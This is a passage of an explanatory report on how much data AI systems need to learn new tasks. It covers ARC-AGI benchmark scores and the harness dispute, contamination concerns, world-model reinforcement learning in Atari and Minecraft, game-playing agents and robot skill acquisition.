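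Frieder's best entries scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition leaderboard and 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 one. These scores are more impressive than a direct comparison with Schema's suggests, because the leaderboards use hidden tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 entry ran on one graphics card for nine hours. No weights changed on the test games, although one of the selected entries in each contest used weights already improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits many complementary choices for the results, so it is unclear how many points the files added.

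Keeping a list of confirmed rules helps only if the agent tests them. *Guessing Without Momentum: A Language Model States the Rules but Skips the Test* (2026) studies a compressed version of the same Qwen model on the public games, and points out that an agent can finish a level while several explanations still fit, then carry the wrong one into the next level. But more testing doesn't always help, because every exploratory action lowers the agent's efficiency score.

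### What replaces the data, and what remains afterwards

All these methods make up for scarce examples with something else:

| Method | What it uses in place of examples | Where it holds the new rule | What remains after the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | Pretraining | Temporary numbers inside the model | Nothing |
| Test-time training | Pretraining, computing, known symmetries | Added weights | Usually nothing |
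| Small networks from scratch | Computing, a well-chosen representation | Weights | A network for those puzzles |
| Program search | Computing, a way to check answers | A program | The program, if saved |
| Agents that keep notes | Pretraining, computing, a harness | Files | The files, if saved |

Pretraining is by far the most expensive of these substitutes, but developers pay for it once and can use it in almost any domain. Human design costs little to run and is often tied to one domain. For example, rotating a grid puzzle gives another valid puzzle, whereas rotating a tax return doesn't give another useful example. Computing is somewhere in between. A system can use it on any problem, but a refinement loop needs a way to check its attempts, which a grid puzzle's example pairs provide and a lawyer's sample letters don't.

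One system's saved programs and notes can help another. Bedi (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public *ARC-AGI-3* games, and the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using them. Because the manuals covered the same games, the result shows that one model can use another's discoveries, but not whether either would learn a new game faster.

To learn the next game faster, a system would have to carry over something more general. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, attempts this by fine-tuning a language model on records of its own program searches, so that later searches start from better guesses. ARC Prize reports that it reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's leaderboard also includes an agent that carries learned weights from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next. It scored 63.1% in May 2026 at a cost of $4,788. The best agents that start every game with their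 original weights scored much higher, but they begin the 25th game with nothing learned from the first 24, whereas a person would at least have learned what such games tend to be like.

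## What have the ARC-AGI tests shown?

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation have published three ARC-AGI tests. Ordinary people can work out the tasks on the spot, but AI systems could not when each test came out. One model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, now scores above 95% on all three. AI systems took about five years to reach high scores on the first test, roughly a year on the second and six months on the third. Most people accept the scores but disagree about how much of the rise reflects better learning and how much comes from practice on similar tasks or better software around the model.

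### The three tests

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like the one in which pink rectangles gain a green border and their holes turn yellow. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells, and *ARC-AGI-3* puts people's average time per puzzle at about 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and together solved every one.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 in the same format, but its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each. A puzzle may require several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In an invented example, a strip along the top of the grid pairs small shapes with colours. The solver has to realise that the strip is a key, recolour the larger copies of each shape to match it, and slide each one to the edge that has its colour. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than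 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to find out which object moves, what the guards do and what ends a level. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels.

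The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed introductory levels to be easier. Random play solves the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

### The puzzles from 2019 to 2026

General language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A much cruder program scored higher, winning a 2020 contest with about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

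Scores jumped in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on public practice puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation had not yet tested a version without that training, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the longer reasoning.

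*ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gains to reasoning. It reports that base models, which answer without reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The public puzzles had been online for more than six years by then, so exposure to them alone was evidently not enough to do well.

ARC-AGI-2 took less time to beat than ARC-AGI-1. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles by running a refinement loop around GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Small teams made similar progress with systems that run offline on limited hardware. The results ARC Prize released on December 4 show that the annual contest's winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and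 that four teams passed the organisers' 85% goal.

Skill at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has not carried over reliably to the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Inferring a rule from examples chosen for them is apparently much easier for these models than deciding what to try, remembering the results and guessing the goal.

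### How the games produce a score

For each level that a system completes, the Foundation compares a, the number of actions the system took, with h, a human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 25, the ratio is 0.8 and the score is its square, 64%. A system that took 40 actions would score 25%, and one that took 200 would score 1%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as people do. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

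Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Here is an invented run:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 132% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 |

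The weighted average is 53.5%. A game's score also can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed, which is 10/15 here, or 67%, so speed on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones. The overall result is the unweighted average of all game scores. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132%. With a 115% cap, this run would score 50.1%.

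The Foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect negligible, because completing a level that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. However, the cut-off also prevents the model from attempting the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

The human baseline has changed once. At launch in March 2026, it was the second-best of about ten first-time players on each level. In April the Foundation replaced this with the median of the players who completed the level, taking the slower of the middle two when their number is even. It said the old baseline could depend on luck. In at least one game, an early choice that players had to make without enough information could rule out the lowest action count, so one lucky player could set a standard that others had no way to reach. The maximum level score also rose from 100% to 115%,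 so that one poor level would matter less in an otherwise excellent run. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain the results later in the year. Every result from September onwards uses the median.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to the published figures. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

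### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the four leading models that the Foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The squared penalty exaggerates weak performance, but it can't explain scores this low. A model that completes only the first level at the human pace scores nearly 5% in a six-level game and nearly 2% in a ten-level game. A score below 1% means that a model usually failed even the first level or took far more actions on it than people did.

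ARC-AGI-3 scores changed little in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Around June, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores began to rise steeply in July.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
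| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These are scores on the 55 hidden games that the Foundation uses to test companies' models. The Foundation's results page gives only one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from their providers' harnesses, and the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably does too. The page therefore lists GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, although they come from different set-ups.

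GPT-6 Astra was the first model to learn the games with less experience than people. With the provider's harness and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of that reduction must come from careful planning after Astra had worked out the rules, so the result does not show that it learned them from half as much evidence. Still, a player who did not understand a game could hardly finish it in so few actions.

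### Which score measures the model?

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes in its visible reply, so the model loses its private reasoning after each move. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, this harness condenses it instead of cutting off the oldest part.

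OpenAI started the dispute in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its engineers found that the model was working out the games' rules afresh on every turn. The standard harness at the time removed the model's earlier reasoning, and it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. That limit left room for about forty frames of 4,096 cells each, and a single hard level can take more moves than that. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and have it available in ChatGPT, so a test that removes it doesn't measure the models as people use them. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

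The Foundation replied that it uses one standard set-up, without company-specific features, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the remaining disagreement was over whether the Foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

The Foundation also chose these minimal conditions on principle, because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without help designed for the task. It had seen that such help can produce misleading scores. A harness from Duke University, developed with three of the public games in mind, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. A large gain like this shows that someone found a good strategy for certain games.

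TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned Astra's 99.9% score, whereas the product on sale is a model. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at full effort. TNW also points out that many outlets, itself included, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

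The Foundation's argument from principle is strong against harnesses like Duke's but much weaker against OpenAI's. Keeping a model's own thoughts and condensing old ones involves no knowledge of the games, and developers can use the same features for any long task. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* even predicted that general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning once did. The higher score is therefore the better measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience.

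The ranking of models depends on the harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra on the provider's. The standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes for a successor with no memory, which is a useful skill but different from generalising to new domains. The rise in scores does not depend on the choice of harness. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and five weeks later Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. The Foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses.

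### The price of a game

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers tried about nine games per session, so the lowest session fee of $115 works out to $12.78 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. At the public games' 42% success rate, each completed game would cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Completing a hidden game would cost more because the hidden games are harder.

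ARC Prize also prices the electricity that a brain uses, at 0.067 cents per game, but Astra's price covers much more than power.

In the standard harness, Astra cost more and scored lower with no reasoning ($49,791, 35.2%) than at full effort ($26,098, 62.7%). This is presumably because a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, and each one costs money. Preserving the reasoning also made runs more efficient. On the runs in which both harnesses solved the game, OpenAI's, which preserves it, used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

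### Practice on similar tasks

The most serious objection to the puzzle scores is that the models had trained on very similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this enough times yields millions of puzzles. A model with that much practice may use the three examples in a test puzzle mainly to recognise a familiar rule.

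*ARC-AGI-3* says the Foundation believes this has happened to the first two tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles.

This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material and that the model could recognise it from the format, but not how much the exposure helped. A model could learn the colour code from public discussion of the puzzles, and the hidden test puzzles differ from the public ones, though not by much. mvakde notes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles already occurs in the training puzzles. The high scores of large models therefore overstate their few-sample learning by an amount that nobody has measured.

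For the same reason, mvakde regards the puzzles as still unsolved when the total training data is small. The small network that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. That is a big improvement, though a model trained from scratch may still have trained on large numbers of machine-made puzzles.

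The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for because their mechanics differ from those of the public ones. Developers can still train a model on puzzle games in general, and there are signs that this contributed to the jump in July. Guanghan Ning runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

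Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from this genre, but adds that Witness can't identify what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of the Foundation replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Ning and Kamradt can both be right, and two games are weak evidence for either view. The model stated the rules before its first move, so it was relying on what it already knew.

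A narrower worry is that companies might have seen the hidden games while the Foundation tested their models. The contest helps check this because entries run offline on a separate set of 55 games that are never sent to any company's servers. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder's system, which scored slightly higher on the contest's public leaderboard, had no learned strategy for exploring the games. Systems that run on a single graphics card therefore score well above what any leading model managed in the spring, even on games that could not have leaked this way.

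### Seeing the grid

Another objection is that the tests measure visual perception. People see a picture, while a model usually receives a long string of symbols, one for each cell, and has to work out that forty of them form a rectangle. Low scores might therefore reflect trouble reading the grid and be weak evidence about the ability to learn.

*ARC-AGI-3* responds that Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the frames, because with the Duke harness it went from 0% to 97.1% on the tr87 variant while receiving the same frames through the same interface. The result doesn't establish this, because the harness also let the model run Python code on earlier frames, and a few lines of code can find a rectangle that the model would miss by reading. Astra's result is better evidence, because it finished nearly every game with the Foundation's own harnesses, which gave it no such tools.

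### What a perfect score proves

Even if a model learns every game without cheating, this shows only that it can learn in settings where nothing happens between turns, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. In such settings, one observation can be enough to learn what a button does. In a noisy domain, such as medicine or sales, the same action can work one time and fail the next, so a learner has to repeat it to find out how often it works. In the earlier calculation for 100-bit rules, allowing for this uncertainty raised the sufficient number of examples about fivefold.

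The ARC Prize Foundation made the games simple on purpose. Turn-based play removes reflexes from the comparison between people and machines, and simple controls keep the difficulty in the game's logic. A much messier test would have made the comparison less precise. But the Foundation acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

The Foundation said in its technical paper that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched human action efficiency on first sight, averaged over all the private games. Astra has done this on the 55 private games it could play. The Foundation reserves the other 55 for the contest, and no model that runs on a company's servers can attempt them. The contest's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

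The Foundation credits Astra with meaningful progress toward generalisation. It says the model can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and pursue a goal there without instructions. The Foundation does not call this AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the Foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

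That is consistent with the Foundation's claim in April that its human results proved AGI had not arrived, though it may seem to have changed its standard. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a system that fails at games ordinary people can learn in ten minutes is not AGI, but one that succeeds has shown only a small part of what the definition requires.

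## How much experience do game-playing agents and robots need?

The ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to act, and a wasted action only lowers the score. When a robot practises stacking plates, each attempt takes time, wears down the robot and sometimes breaks plates. Recent systems have learned tasks from anywhere between zero and a hundred million live actions, but those that needed few usually relied on a lot of other data or computing.

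### Why trial and error takes so long

Plain reinforcement learning starts with a network that acts more or less at random, and it makes no progress until it receives its first reward. Suppose a game offers four actions at each step and gives its first point only after one particular sequence of ten actions. A random player has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that sequence on a given attempt.

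When a reward does arrive, the system still has to work out which actions led to it. An experienced Minecraft player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Some of those actions are essential, many make no difference, and a few are probably mistakes. The system can't tell which are which from one success, so it has to compare many attempts.

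The usual remedy is to estimate how much future reward each action leads to. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the standard equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. It equals the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. The factor γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. Because each value depends on the next one, a system that has learned to value standing beside a diamond with an iron pickaxe can then learn to value the steps that lead there.

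But each estimate depends on other estimates, which are poor at first, and taking the maximum favours whichever action the system happens to overrate. Distant rewards also provide a weaker signal. With γ at 0.997, the value Hafner and colleagues used, a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds in Minecraft, keeps only 5% of its value.

A robot can need a prohibitive amount of practice. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using vision. At ten interactions a second, a single physical hand would have to practise non-stop for almost four months.

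### Two hours per Atari game

Atari 100k, a common test of sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, uses 26 old video games and allows 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to about two hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the formula that makes the games comparable:

normalised score = (system − random player) / (human − random player)

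A random player scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. Feigenbaum and colleagues call that reference average human performance, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the reference scores to professional players.

EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It learns a world model from its own play. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow. To plan each move, the system uses this model to simulate what might follow several candidate actions, drops the weaker ones and runs its remaining simulations on the rest.

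EfficientZero V2 also learns more from old recordings of play by returning to moments in them and estimating how well it would do from there with its current skill. For example, an early recording may show the player dying soon after entering a corridor that is actually safe, only because it was still playing badly. The system makes new estimates only for older recordings, and only after the early stage of training, because an inaccurate model would make the estimates worse.

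The averages hide some severe failures. EfficientZero V2 beats the human reference in 15 games and falls short in 11. In this selection, the last column applies the formula to the published scores:

| Game | Random player | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152.1 | 1,971.0 | 22,773.5 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
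| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,557.7 | 0.2 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,974.0 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack alone account for more than a third of the mean. In Private Eye, a detective game, the player has to search a city for clues and stolen goods, so the large rewards are far apart. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point only by crossing a busy road, and random play never gets it across.

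Luck matters a lot in a game like Freeway. The method in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 13 points on it over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25, as we would expect if some runs found the first point and others never did. Atari 100k also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, so a broader selection would probably show more failures.

Agents can also do well on this test without a world model. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) scored a mean of 2.25 without planning ahead. It trains a large network intensively on stored experience and periodically resets part of the network to keep it from fitting that experience too closely. BBF also learns to predict what will happen next, but only to improve how it represents the screen.

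EfficientZero V2's record, from March 2024, still seems to stand. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports mean scores of 1.34 for its own system and 1.46 for another, DIAMOND, and *NASDAQ* reports 0.93. Feigenbaum and colleagues instead report the average of the middle half of scores, which limits the influence of games like Breakout. They raised this figure from 0.84 to 0.96 by combining five copies of BBF and averaging their estimates, which took about eight times as much computation. Making BBF's network five times larger took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72.

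### Minecraft from recordings

A system can practise inside a world model instead of using it to plan each move. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that this saves data because the system needs real interaction only to build the model. Once the model is accurate, the system can do its trial and error there.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood and make a wooden pickaxe, then use each pickaxe to get materials for a better one. Every copy that the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

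Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not play the live game during training. Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, so that it could predict the next frames of video from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained the agent to imitate useful stretches of play and to predict rewards, using labels for events such as crafting a pickaxe. The agent then started from moments in the recordings, continued playing inside the world model, and learned to favour the actions that led to predicted rewards.

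In 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which had learned from far more general data, imitated the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent had trained on 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4, and rarely got beyond making sticks.

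Dreamer 4's seven diamonds in 1,000 hours is still far below an experienced player's rate of one every 20 minutes, and the researchers guided the agent through a fixed series of subgoals. It also used more hours of play than DreamerV3, whose 100 million steps come to about 1,400 hours. Its advance is that it can learn from recordings, which may already exist, and learning from them doesn't require a half-trained robot to practise in a real kitchen.

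The model can also learn from those recordings when most of them lack action labels. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours, the model's predictions gained 85% of the benefit of full labelling by one measure of image accuracy and all of it by another. This could matter a great deal for robots, because video is much easier to find than records of what someone pressed.

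### Training an agent to adapt

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which was trained by meta-learning to practise learning new tasks. It trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks, many of which have hidden rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. If the goal is to hold a purple cube, the agent has to discover this rule by experiment.

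Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so what it discovers in one attempt can help in the next. The team trained the agent on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, using software to select those at the edge of the agent's ability. During tests, the agent's weights stayed fixed.

The agent typically tried different combinations of objects at first, then repeated whatever had worked, but more efficiently. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported that the game lagged. People solved some tasks that the agent didn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

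The Adaptive Agent could learn a new task within minutes, but only after 100 billion training steps, or more than a century of play at 30 steps a second. As in Baxter's theory, training on more data in total reduced the amount needed for each new task, and this helped mainly with tasks like those in training.

### Agents built on language models

More recent game-playing agents get much of their prior knowledge from language models. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team fine-tuned a Gemini model on play from seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports tests on two games that were not in its gameplay training data, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

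In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which was not built on Gemini, completed tasks in two. Gemini was pretrained on plenty of writing about Minecraft, so ASKA, a game that first became available in 2024, is a better test of novelty. SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor in ASKA, by more than ten percentage points.

People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a human newcomer. But the team could measure only people's first attempts, because people had learned the game after two or three tasks. The comparison therefore covers initial ability but not speed of learning. SIMA 2 can also improve in a new environment by practising tasks that Gemini models set and score.

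A language model can sometimes skip most of the practice by reading the rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of games and simulated control tasks. Codex wrote, tested and revised a program for each one. The finished programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and some tasks needed no trial and error. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) had earlier used language models to write and refine programs for Atari games, also with far fewer interactions than standard methods.

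Source code amounts to a perfect world model, but few real tasks come with one. Without it, a system has to infer each rule from what it observes. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rule must operate before a neural network can predict its effects. They pretrained the network on some ARC-AGI-3 games, then let it update its weights after every action in others. For half of the 69 rules they tracked, the network reached an average accuracy of 70% within 36 occurrences, and for 62% it did so within 100. A rule about movement can operate that often within minutes, but a rule about rotating a piece may come up only a few times in a level.

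### Robots

How well a simulated robot learns from limited experience depends heavily on the task. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on standard control tasks with camera images as input, each scored out of 1,000. It scored 889 at making a two-legged figure walk after 100,000 interactions, but after 200,000 it scored only 433 at making a four-legged figure walk and 206 at making a one-legged figure hop.

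Practice is harder still with physical robots, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt and check whether it worked. Developers can adapt general-purpose robot models such as Octo and OpenVLA instead of starting from scratch. How much more data the robot then needs depends on what is new. Opening a stiffer drawer is a variation on a known task, while lifting a lid for the first time is a new task. Doing either with a different arm also requires adapting to a new body.

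*CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for learning a new skill and for coping with variations on it. Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from a closed cabinet but has no skill for opening cabinets. CHASE has a general-purpose model attempt the movement a limited number of times, with feedback on each failure. It uses the successful parts of these attempts to train a small network for that one skill, and keeps the network only if it passes tests in new configurations.

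| Skill | Time to acquire | Success in validation | Success in later reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a drawer or cabinet | At most 30 minutes | At least 80% | At least 75% |
| Lifting an object that blocks the view | At most 40 minutes | At least 80% | At least 70% |
| Removing a lid | At most 30 minutes | At least 80% | At least 75% |

The times cover practice, training and validation. The last column measures variation within a known task, such as a different shape, starting position or viewpoint. When the robot lacked a skill the task required but knew where to look, CHASE succeeded in 60–85% of attempts, depending on the scene. Robots limited to their existing skills succeeded in 0–10%. A general-purpose model that worked out the movement afresh each time, without saving it as a skill, succeeded in 25–50%.

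These tests with missing skills took place in simulation. On a physical robot, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested searching and inspecting cluttered spaces, with success rates of 55–85%. The times they report for those tests exclude training. Half an hour is therefore a promising figure for short movements in simulation, but not yet evidence that a physical robot can learn a new skill that quickly. The tests also don't show how quickly a robot could adapt to a new body, because the robot stayed the same while it learned.

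### Computing in place of experience

World models reduce the need for real experience by using more computing. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips. Some of the computing goes into generating images of the imagined future, but a system can skip this step by predicting only a compressed description of that future. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) found that an agent trained this way on two puzzle games succeeded more often than other agents with world models.

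Using eight times the computing for a modest improvement makes more sense when each real attempt ties up a robot or risks breaking something. Atari games are easy to run on a computer, so a developer who only wants a high score could let the system play for longer instead.

The exchange also works only if the model's predictions are good enough to learn from. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of getting 15 steps in a row right, but almost no chance of getting 1,000 right. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that even the 15 steps DreamerV3 imagines may be too many. A human player completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, but its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. An agent that practises in such a model can learn tricks that work only because of the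 model's mistakes.

A new domain is especially difficult because the model has no experience of it. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the main world. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three but gave it the actions only for the main world. It still predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well, with 76–80% of the benefit of full action labelling. When they trained it on the main world alone, it generated the Nether poorly. The model could apply what it had learned about the controls to a new dimension, but it needed video of that dimension before an agent could usefully practise there.

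## Does success on puzzles carry over to working domains?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in November 2026. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The results are compatible because a job takes much more than quick learning.

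A direct test of whether fast learning carries over to work would compare models that differ only in how quickly they learn puzzles. Nobody seems to have run one. Ordinary comparisons between models can't replace it, because newer models tend to be better at both puzzles and work for many reasons. The available evidence is less direct and comes from tests that use material closer to work, and from tests of what a system can do with a puzzle's rule once it has found it.

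### A language from a grammar book

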